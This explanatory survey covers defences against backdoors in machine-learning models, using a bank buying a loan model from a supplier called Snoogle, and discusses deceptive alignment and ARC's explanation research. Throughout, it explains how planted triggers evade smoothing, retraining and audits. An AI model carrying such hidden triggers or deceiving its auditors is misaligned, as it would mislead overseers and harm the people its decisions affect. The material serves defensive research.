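Some of these methods depend on traces that deceptive alignment might not leave. A memory search can recover a poisoned example only if the training data contained one. Khilar's method relies on a clean original model, and Haselhorst and colleagues' method relies on a clean public model as its starting point. If ordinary training tended to make models deceptive, these comparison models might be deceptive too. These are inferences from how the methods work.

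Unplanned triggers would also be hard to tell from ordinary behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, notes that a language model already contains countless conditions that resemble backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes it answer in Spanish. The post concludes that defenders who don't know which bad behaviour to look for will get many false positives. Haselhorst and colleagues are more optimistic, but someone still has to examine the suspicious prompts and decide whether the behaviour is harmful.

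Probes may have a better chance, because they look for signs of the bad behaviour instead of remnants of the data that taught it. Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* work, described one such probe in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. His team had made it from the difference in the model's activity between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was deceptively aligned. He called the result suggestive but said it didn't imply that the method would work in practice. The team had trained the deceptive behaviour into a model that already followed instructions well, and a model that became deceptive by itself might represent its plans differently.

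## Removing or preventing a backdoor without detecting it

The bank could process every model it buys to disable any backdoor, without searching for one first. One of the researchers who proved the 2022 theorems, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Undetectability doesn't rule out removing a backdoor, because a cleaning procedure doesn't have to tell backdoored models from honest ones. The bank could remove any backdoor by throwing the model away and training a new one, but that would waste what it paid for. A useful procedure has to keep the model accurate and cost much less than training from scratch.

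Undetectability limits how the bank can check that the cleaning worked. If an auditor could tell cleaned backdoored models from cleaned honest ones, they could also tell the originals apart by cleaning them first. So for a white-box undetectable backdoor, cleaned models look alike to the bank whether or not Snoogle's key still works on them. The bank therefore needs a proof that the cleaning procedure works, because it can't confirm this by inspecting the cleaned models. This is an inference from the definition of white-box undetectability.

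### Averaging over noisy copies

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a remedy called randomised smoothing. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the model M on all of them and averages the answers. The smoothed model is

S(x) = the average of M(x + t), for t drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where σ sets the amount of noise. The theorem covers models whose output lies between −1 and 1. It assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a region of finite volume in d dimensions, and that the correct answer f(x) changes by at most Lr when the input moves a distance r. It then guarantees two things:

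- |S(x) − S(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y.
- The average error of S is at most the average error of M plus 2Lσ√d.

The first guarantee needs no assumption about M or f. Noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from almost the same distribution, so M's average outputs on them can't differ much. Computing the overlap of the two normal distributions exactly reduces the constant from e√2, about 3.84, to about 0.80. With 1,000 noisy copies, the bank can estimate S(x) to within 0.1 about 99% of the time, however many dimensions the input has.

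A one-dimensional example shows how smoothing works. Suppose the only input is the loan amount in thousands of dollars, and the model should refuse (−1) everything above 20. Snoogle plants a backdoor that makes the model approve (+1) any amount within 0.05 of 50. If the bank smooths with σ = 1, only 4% of the noisy copies of a request for 50 fall within that range. The average output is −0.92, so the bank still refuses the loan.

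Snoogle could respond by widening the strip to run from 48 to 52. Then 95% of the copies would land in it, the average would be +0.91, and the bank would approve. Raising σ to 5 would bring the average down to −0.38, and the bank would refuse again. But if loans between 48 and 52 should be approved because a government scheme guarantees them, the same smoothing would make the bank wrongly refuse them. Because smoothing can remove legitimate exceptions as well as planted ones, the theorem requires the correct answer to change slowly.

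The guarantee is also weak against distant triggers. If σ = 1, a customer who wants 60 but asks for 50 has moved ten times the noise radius. The theorem then allows the two answers to differ by up to 38, which rules out nothing because they can't differ by more than 2 anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows σ can plan for it. For example, Snoogle could encode its signatures with an error-correcting code so that they remain valid after the bank adds noise.

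*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a related result for classifiers that answer only yes or no. If a fraction p of the noisy copies get the majority answer, that answer stays the same everywhere within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the wide strip with σ = 1, this correctly certifies the backdoor's answer, "approve", for every amount within 1.69 of 50.

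In high dimensions, Snoogle can corrupt a wide neighbourhood without anyone noticing. If the inputs fill a ball in 1,000 dimensions, a ball of half the radius contains only about one part in 10³⁰¹ of the volume. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing does not defend effectively against malicious backdoors, although it can work against ordinary adversarial examples.

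Smoothing over a large enough radius can also require the true function to be almost constant for the theorem to guarantee accuracy. The sparse Fourier-feature key described earlier has length 20 in 10,000 dimensions. To keep S from changing by more than 0.25 over that distance, the bank needs σ to be about 64, even with the smaller constant. The theorem then guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the correct answer takes a distance of at least 256,000 to go from −1 to 1. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, no two inputs are more than 100 apart, so the correct answer would have to be almost constant. The theorem's bounds are pessimistic, however, and the bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data.

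### Training the model further

Training the model a little more on the bank's own data may not disrupt a backdoor. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network computes the same function, is larger by a constant factor and has one extra layer.

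The rewriting places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. The proof uses units that output 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter that copy's answer, but the other two outvote it. A small change to the final unit also has no effect, because the unchanged copies all agree and any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result as the actual threshold of 1.5. The output therefore doesn't respond to a small change in any single weight, so every derivative is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

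This says less about real fine-tuning than it might seem to. The following limits are inferences from the proof:

- The bank would notice that further training had no effect at all, even on the behaviour it wanted to change.
- Anyone who could read the weights would see three identical copies.
- The theorem covers losses that depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly.
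- The proof concerns gradients, which measure the effect of changing one weight at a time. A defender who altered many weights together could change two copies at once.

The signature backdoor persists in a more realistic way. The bank's data contains no valid signatures, so the signature check gives the same negative result on every training example. If the check ends in a ReLU, that result falls where the function's slope is zero, so training doesn't change the weights behind the check. The rest of the network can still adapt normally.

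The 2022 paper leaves open whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training. The Fourier-feature backdoor looks fragile, because every hidden unit's weights must have a nearly half-integer inner product with the key. If the key has length 20, changing each hidden weight at random by about 0.02 would shift these products by about 0.4 and destroy most of the pattern. But it would disturb the model's response to ordinary inputs of similar length just as much, so the bank would have to refit the output weights, which is all the training this model involves. This estimate is inferred from the construction, and gradient descent might change the weights less randomly.

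### Self-correction

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* takes a different approach, based on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. For some functions, the output on any particular input can be computed from the outputs on several random inputs. A program that is right on most inputs can therefore be used to correct its own mistakes.

Alam and Saalmann explain this using polynomials over a finite field, where arithmetic is modulo a prime. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 2a + 3b modulo 101, and Snoogle has made the model return 0 on the input (10, 20), where the answer should be 80. The bank picks a random direction, say (7, 4), and takes one and then two steps from the input, reaching (17, 24) and (24, 28). The model correctly returns 5 and 31. Along any straight line, the correct answer changes by the same amount with each step, so the correct answer at the start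 must be 2 × 5 − 31 = −21, which is 80 modulo 101.

Each point the bank queried was uniformly random rather than the trigger itself, so Snoogle couldn't reliably corrupt the answers without making the whole model inaccurate. For a polynomial of degree d, the bank needs d + 1 points on the line. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. The bank can repeat the process with new directions and take the most common result.

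### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a procedure of this kind a mitigator. It can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples from the true distribution D. A global mitigator returns a complete clean model. A local mitigator receives one input x* and returns only the answer for x*, which can require far fewer resources.

Their definition of security does not require defining a backdoor. For each D, the defender fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models before seeing the suspect model, such as the distribution an honest training procedure would produce. The mitigator is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, it outputs an accurate model whose distribution is nearly the canonical one. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions is negligible. Snoogle may choose any accurate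 model, but its choice has almost no effect on the model the bank ends up using.

The bank can use random labelled examples to check that the suspect model is accurate enough. It has to assume only that D belongs to a suitable family, so the security of the method depends on the task and not on the supplier.

The definition also does not refer to anyone planting the backdoor. By inference, it would apply equally to a model that developed hidden behaviour during ordinary training, provided the model was accurate enough and the task had the right structure.

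### Which functions can be cleaned

The global mitigator works on inputs made of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For instance, the rule "approve if at least two of three conditions hold" is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every weight that isn't zero has size at least τ. The rule above is ½-heavy.

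The mitigator first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model and lists the parities that have large weights in it. If the model disagrees with the correct labels on at most one input in 576, each of its weights is provably within 1/6 of the corresponding weight in the true rule. The true rule's four parities therefore have weights of at least 1/3 in the suspect model, and all other parities have weights of at most 1/6, so a cut-off between these values recovers exactly the right list. The mitigator then discards the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. Snoogle's model contributes only the list, which would be the same for any sufficiently accurate model.

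Mitigation can take far less computation than learning from scratch. If the correct answer depends on 10 unknown bits out of 1,024, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of 10. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn functions of log n unknown bits from random examples. But the mitigator must start with an extremely accurate model. By the theorem's bound, the model in this example could be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. The inputs must also be uniformly random bit strings, so the theorem doesn't cover loan applications.

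The local mitigators handle numerical answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, with inputs distributed uniformly over a convex region of n-dimensional space. They also use a line through x*, but choosing points on it takes more care than in a finite field. If the region is a ball centred at x*, a point chosen uniformly along a radius has a 50% chance of lying within half the radius of the centre, while a point chosen uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball has only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being that close. Queries chosen uniformly along the line would therefore often fall where the model could be wrong without hurting its overall accuracy. The paper's sampling method instead picks points on a line through x* so that each is uniformly distributed over the whole region.

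For a linear function, the mitigator queries two such points, extends the line through their answers to estimate the value at x*, then repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

This method makes the answers less precise. In high dimensions, both points are usually far from x* but at similar distances from it, so small errors in the model's answers at those points grow when the mitigator extends the line. The theorem allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20n. If a model with 100 inputs predicts how much a customer can afford to borrow, the bank needs the model to be right to within 50 cents on most inputs to get an answer within $1,000 on every input. Snoogle can still decide where in that $1,000 margin the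 answer falls. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a second version uses labelled examples to remove this bias, with errors growing by a factor of about n^0.9.

The loss of precision is severe for polynomials of higher degree. With 100 inputs and degree 3, the constants in the proof require the suspect model to be about 10¹⁵ times more precise than the cleaned answer, which is close to the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. Some loss is unavoidable if the mitigator must recover the true polynomial's value from queries alone. For example, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) is nearly zero on almost all of a high-dimensional ball but equals 1 at the centre. A model that returns 0 everywhere could be an accurate version of either this polynomial or the zero polynomial, so the mitigator can't tell from queries whether the true value at the centre is 1 or 0.

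### When cleaning costs as much as learning

A mitigator that can only query the suspect model can't do less work than ordinary learning across all distributions, even if the supplier is honest and the model is perfect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show this by adapting a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman. He showed that if a learning method must work for every distribution, querying the labelling function gives no real advantage over random examples, and such queries are all the mitigator has beyond what an ordinary learner has.

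The same is true of a uniform distribution if the labels have no structure. If every input has its own random label, the bank can't learn anything about the label it cares about by querying other inputs. The parity results are possible because they fix the distribution and rely on structure that makes such queries useful.

In this setting the attacker may choose x* but not the distribution, which comes from nature. The attacker's control is reversed in the defendability game of Christiano and colleagues. The mitigators therefore cover the case where Snoogle's customers deliberately alter their applications, but only for tasks with the right structure.

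Nobody has shown that the tasks people give to large language models have such a structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also asks whether a mitigator could do better by reading the weights, since its methods only query the model.

### Defences that wait for the input

A local mitigator acts after an input arrives, while a global one commits to a finished model beforehand. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that waiting for the input can make a defence strictly stronger. They study adversarial inputs in general rather than planted backdoors, and in their setting the defender trains the model.

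In this setting, the defender publishes a model, and the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs. A passive defender must answer with the published model, while an active one may first do more computation or collect more data. Both kinds of defender succeed if they answer mostly correctly or flag the batch at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs, so mitigation and detection both count as success.

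For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, there is a constructed case in which an active defender can resist attackers who have about K examples. The defender trains on about K examples, then on about √K more after seeing the batch. If K is one million, the second stage takes roughly 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. In the same case, no passive defender with about K examples can resist even attackers who have only slightly more than √K. A similar gap exists for computing time. The proofs rely on several strong cryptographic assumptions and specially designed tasks, so they show that waiting can help, but not how much it would help a deployed language model.

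For classification, by contrast, Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable task has at least one of two things: a defender who can publish a model that withstands every much smaller attacker, or a single attack that fools every much smaller defender, including those who compute after seeing the input. "Much smaller" means roughly the square root of the other side's size. If only the attack exists for a bank's task, the bank would have to use more computation or change the task.

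### Proving that training was honest

The bank could also try to prevent a backdoor by requiring Snoogle to prove cryptographically that the model came from the agreed training procedure. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes the usual form, a zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer first commits to a dataset, which fixes it without revealing it. The proof then shows that the trainer trained the model correctly on that dataset, and reveals nothing else about the model or the data.

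A proof of this kind could stop the obfuscation-based backdoor if it covered every step from the data to the finished network, because Snoogle plants that backdoor by inserting a trigger condition between training and obfuscation. This is an inference from the construction.

For the Fourier-feature backdoor, where Snoogle tampers only with the random draws, the proof has to cover the randomness too. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to do this:

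1. The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
2. Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly.
3. Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol.

The second option is hard because no test of the finished numbers can show whether they were drawn honestly, so the proof has to be about where they came from. In a simple version of the third, each server commits to a random string, then all the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit with exclusive-or. The honest server's string makes the result random because the others had to commit to theirs before seeing it. A dishonest server could force a restart by refusing to reveal its string, but this would let it reject results, not choose them.

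The first option is simpler for some models. In the Fourier-feature and statistically undetectable constructions, training never changes the weights that hold the backdoor. A bank that supplied the random seed could regenerate those weights and compare them with the delivered ones, without a cryptographic proof. It should reveal the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the data and the program; otherwise Snoogle could adapt them to the seed. Both this check and the timing of the reveal are inferences. If training changes every weight, the bank needs a proof that covers the training too.

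### The cost in 2026

Such proofs require far more work from the trainer than training alone. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is much harder than proving that a model produced a given output, because training takes a long time, carries its state from step to step and often uses randomness. The survey traces the idea to Garg and colleagues, who defined zero-knowledge proofs of training and measured which parts require the most work. A later system, Kaizen, combines proofs across many training steps more efficiently. Another, ZkAudit, has the provider commit to the data and weights and prove that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then ask for further facts about both.

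Researchers were still working on the main obstacles in late 2026. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make proofs of training efficient for large language models. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) develops interactive proofs for rounded calculations, which matter because neural networks train with rounded numbers while most proof systems use exact ones. *OVIG* (2026) pursues optimistic verification, which usually accepts a result unless someone checks it and finds a discrepancy. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also seeks to make training trustworthy when the trainer is not. In April, Alam and Saalmann judged that verification still needed practical work to be efficient enough for models of current size.

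Proofs that took less computation would still leave the bank exposed to bad data. A commitment stops Snoogle from changing the dataset later, but doesn't show that the dataset was clean to begin with. Alam and Saalmann note that secure two-party computation, in which the bank and Snoogle train the model jointly without revealing their data to each other, has the same limitation. It can force Snoogle to follow the protocol, but it can't prevent data poisoning.

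The bank must also know which training procedure to ask for. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verification much harder when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because Snoogle then helps design the procedure it later proves it followed. If the agreed procedure tends to produce deceptively aligned models, a valid proof would show only that Snoogle followed it.

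## Explanations supplied with the model instead of extracted from it

A proof of honest training shows the bank how Snoogle made a model. Snoogle could instead explain what the model does, in enough detail for the bank to check. The argument that no efficient certifier can approve honest models while rejecting backdoored ones assumes that the certifier receives only weights and data, so it does not cover a certifier that also receives an explanation from the trainer.

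### A certificate that only the trainer can write

Let V be an efficient procedure that takes a model M and an explanation π, and returns 1 if it accepts. The bank needs two things from it:

- If M has a trigger, V(M, π) = 0 for every π, including one that Snoogle wrote to deceive the bank. This makes V sound.
- Whoever trains an honest model can efficiently produce a π for which V(M, π) = 1.

Both are compatible with white-box undetectability. An auditor who has only the weights must find π before using V. If they could find it efficiently, they could tell honest models from backdoored ones by running the search and then V. So undetectability implies that explanations are hard to recover from the weights, but the trainer may still be able to write them easily. This is an inference from the definitions, as is the example below.

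Suppose again that an honest trainer adds a final step that refuses all loans above $1 million, then obfuscates the network. The explanation consists of the readable circuit and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. The bank repeats the obfuscation, confirms that the result is identical to the network it received, and reads the final step. Obfuscation never changes what a program computes, so a network that passes this check obeys the limit on every input. Snoogle's backdoored network approves some $2 million loans, so no explanation of it can pass the check. An auditor without the explanation still can't tell the two networks apart.

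This check doesn't depend on how Snoogle trained the model, but it covers only the loan limit. It also requires Snoogle to reveal the circuit, which Snoogle obfuscated to protect it. A zero-knowledge proof that a suitable circuit exists would keep the circuit hidden but would require much more computation.

An explanation cannot help if honestly trained models also have triggers. Anyone can fool an honestly trained Fourier-feature model, so a sound verifier V would have to reject it whatever explanation the trainer supplied.

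A trainer whose models have no triggers may be unable to prove that they have none. Suppose every honest model contains the harmless check from the proof about obfuscated networks, which fires if part of the input, p, satisfies G(p) = r, where G is the pseudorandom generator. In an honest model r is truly random, so almost certainly no p satisfies the equation. Snoogle instead sets r = G(s*) for a secret s*, so an input with p = s* triggers the check.

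If an efficient procedure could write acceptable explanations for the honest models, Snoogle could run the same procedure on its own models. V would have to accept Snoogle's models about as often as the honest ones, or else the procedure and V together could tell the generator's output from a random string. A sound V accepts none of Snoogle's models, so it must reject almost all the honest ones. The honest trainer knows everything about how the model was made but has no secret that would prove r harmless, so the bank would need evidence of where r came from.

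A model without triggers may have no short proof that it has none, because the proof must cover every input. If every true claim of this kind had a short, easily checked proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a weaker standard than proof. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, Gowers would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if nobody could prove it.

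ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits using gates that never send two inputs to the same output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
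- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all 3n-bit strings, P would be an enormous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of violations is therefore 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ, and the chance of none is about e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, that means about a million expected violations and a chance of roughly one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ of none. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, which allows at most about 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different circuits at this size, so we wouldn't expect any of them to have the property by chance. Some circuits do have it for a reason. For example, the circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

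ARC chose this property partly because sampling can't determine whether a circuit has it. An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input, which a verifier could check well enough by trying a few random inputs. With n = 100, finding a violation of P by testing random inputs that end in n zeros would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, so replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers explain that the 99% version is much easier for the verifier, because it only has to detect some structure that could plausibly produce P. They add that small circuits with the property have turned out to have very obvious structure, though larger ones may not.

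They also acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argues that most mathematical truths are arbitrary facts with no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replies that the principle concerns only events so unlikely that not even one would be expected among the available candidates. Ten one-in-a-hundred events in 1,000 cases need no explanation, because chance would produce about that many.

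*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100% among circuits that lack property P, although the advice and the checking time may grow very quickly. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. But a disproof is likely to be very hard to find, because the conjecture would be true if NP equalled coNP. Disproving it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

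### What the conjecture would give a certifier

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a short piece of advice that a verifier will accept. ARC would take that as support for its belief that surprising behaviour in neural networks has explanations. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith in that belief and change its research direction.

The conjecture would not provide a way to find the advice, and V would not be sound in the sense the bank needs. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ essentially different inputs matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a violation, so the expected number of violations is one. About 37% of such circuits have property P by chance. V must accept all of them, and since they look no different from the other 63%, ARC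 expects V to accept those as well.

The weakness is worse for backdoors. A circuit that flips its last n bits unless another part of the input meets a trigger condition has property P exactly when no input meets that condition. ARC uses circuits of this form to prove that deciding P is hard. These circuits look nothing like random ones, so the 99% clause doesn't limit how often V accepts those with triggers. This application to certifiers is an inference from the conjecture's wording.

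### Random neural networks as a baseline

To call something a coincidence, we need to know what would happen by chance. For reversible circuits, that calculation relies on different inputs giving nearly independent outputs. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows when neural networks with random weights also have this property.

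They scale the inputs and weights so that each unit's value, before its activation function σ, has variance 1 at every layer. If two inputs give a unit values with correlation k, the correlation one layer later is

C(k) = ⟨σ(z₁)σ(z₂)⟩ / ⟨σ(z)²⟩,

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k, and the angle brackets mean an average. When k = 0, this equals ⟨σ(z)⟩² / ⟨σ(z)²⟩, which is zero only if σ averages to zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that for nonlinear activation functions with zero average, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. For others, it settles at a positive value.

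The ReLU function is never negative, so it fails this test. Two inputs with uncorrelated values at one layer have a correlation of 0.32 at the next, and further layers push it towards 1. Tanh passes because it is symmetric about zero. A ReLU with 1/√(2π), about 0.40, subtracted from its output also passes. With this shifted ReLU, a small correlation falls by about 27% per layer, so 0.1 becomes roughly 0.0002 after 20 layers.

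The result depends on an approximation for wide networks, and it guarantees only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width. The dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits, and networks might have to be exponentially wide to match that.

Dunbar and Aaronson also state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and say they are agnostic about whether it is true. A network has their surprising property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate. In a random network, each of these inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the expected number of violations is one. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these, though the conjecture lets it accept only 1% of random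 networks. The statement therefore seems to need a repair, such as checking only half of the output coordinates, which would raise the expected number of violations to 2^(n/2). This correction is an inference from their definitions.

### Explanations that assume nothing is hidden

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those that don't matter, and these bounds add up until the guarantee is weak. A heuristic explanation instead gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, so newly discovered structure can overturn the estimate.

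ARC measures the quality of such an explanation in bits of surprise. Its example is an eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the outputs.

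If Snoogle wrote the explanation, it could leave out the trigger condition, and the bank would get the same estimate as for a model without a backdoor. ARC expects to build explanations in parallel with training, partly to account for possible backdoors. According to Winer, it is probably infeasible for cryptographic reasons to start from the finished weights and extract everything the model has learned, but it may be possible to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

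ARC doesn't require the explainer's result to be verifiable. *Competing with sampling* considers a training process that tries many sets of weights until it finds one with an unusual average output. An explainer with access to the search can report that the weights are unusual, but may have no short way to prove it. The same approach would also handle the check G(p) = r, since an explainer with access to Snoogle's computation of r from s* could report that a trigger exists. The approach therefore suits a developer that runs the explainer during its own training. The bank would have to trust Snoogle's explainer or demand a proof that Snoogle ran it properly.

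### Matching sampling

Since 2025, ARC has pursued a more measurable goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. An estimator receives a network's weights and an explanation of about the same length, and must estimate the network's average output. If it may use as much computation as running the network on N inputs, its squared error should be at most

(variance of the output) / N,

which is what averaging N random samples would achieve. Otherwise, the explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC requires this accuracy on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

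The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it may never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. If it finds that a network outputs 1 on 100 inputs but has no explanation for this, those inputs add only 100/2ⁿ to its estimate of the average output. A sampler would estimate from the same inputs that the average was close to 1.

In one version of the principle, an explaining algorithm monitors training and takes about as long as training does. ARC considers doubling the cost of training a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, gives a reason to hope that explanations can be found this quickly. If an explanation is no larger than the model, a random search for it should take no longer than a random search for the model. The post also identifies finding explanations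 as the main technical risk.

ARC's main result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. They track cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution's mean, its covariances and its departures from a normal distribution. At each layer, they calculate how the weights and activation functions change the cumulants up to a chosen order K.

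For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of this method is provably faster than sampling by a factor of the width n, if the target error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

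ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that compete with sampling on other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to reveal a rare trigger. Suppose a model fails with probability p. The variance of the failure indicator is about p, so with computation equivalent to N samples, the principle allows a squared error of p/N. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever N is below 1/p. If p is 10⁻⁹ and N is a million, its error is about 30 times smaller than the principle allows. For a trigger with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, always answering zero would remain acceptable until N reached about 3 ×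 10³⁸. This conclusion is an inference from the error bound. ARC hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling will do far better on networks with a lot of structure.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of method can estimate lower probabilities. They changed the final activation function so that a network returned 1 only when a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than one in 5,695, or about two in a million. The method still beat the alternatives down to nearly 10,000 times lower.

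That is impressive for a random network, whose rare large outputs are the tail of a nearly normal distribution. The mean and the next few cumulants contain a lot of information about that tail. A signature check that passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ would change those statistics by a similarly tiny amount, so an estimator that used only them would miss it. This too is an inference from the method. Wu and colleagues say that handling trained or adversarially chosen networks seems to require access to the process that produced them.

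Even if an explanation revealed the signature check, the estimator could correctly report that typical inputs trigger it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bank would still be exposed to anyone with the signing key. ARC plans to address this by also searching for the input distribution on which the model fails most often. *Competing with sampling* notes that the search must include distributions nobody can feasibly sample from, such as inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. The estimated failure rate on inputs with valid signatures would be close to 1, even if nobody could produce such an input. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* similarly claims that good estimates for frontier models should expose deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaves well on every training input.

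### Objections to the programme

A former ARC researcher has argued that the programme is unlikely to get that far, mainly because some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data does, and an explanation of the network has to include that as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it will never reveal deception.

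Trying to explain everything would be no better. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. An explainer designed to favor deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory. The former researcher saw no way to direct those resources towards the facts that matter for safety.

ARC has since become more ambitious and now aims to explain everything that is purely computation, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. It would accept only facts about the outside world without explanation, and it prefers the simplest facts from which the model's performance follows. "The model always behaves well" would be a poor candidate because it is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now plans to use a single explanation, about as large as the model,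 rather than divide a budget among particular behaviours. This explanation should help answer typical questions about the model, while the estimator uses its own computation for unstructured details.

This answer makes the goal clearer but more ambitious. Winer argues that we can learn about the outside world from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. He makes an exception for data poisoning.

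Another objection concerns access to training. Companies often build new models by training an existing one further. If nobody recorded an explanation when the original was trained, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain from scratch. A bank that bought a model built on someone else's would face the same problem.

There is still little evidence from trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, which ARC presents as difficult tests for any ambitious form of interpretability. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator needs advice about structure, and that continued failure on toy examples would be a serious warning sign. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, describes the work on random networks as the programme's one concrete result. In *returning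 to arc*, Christiano says that if the programme is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
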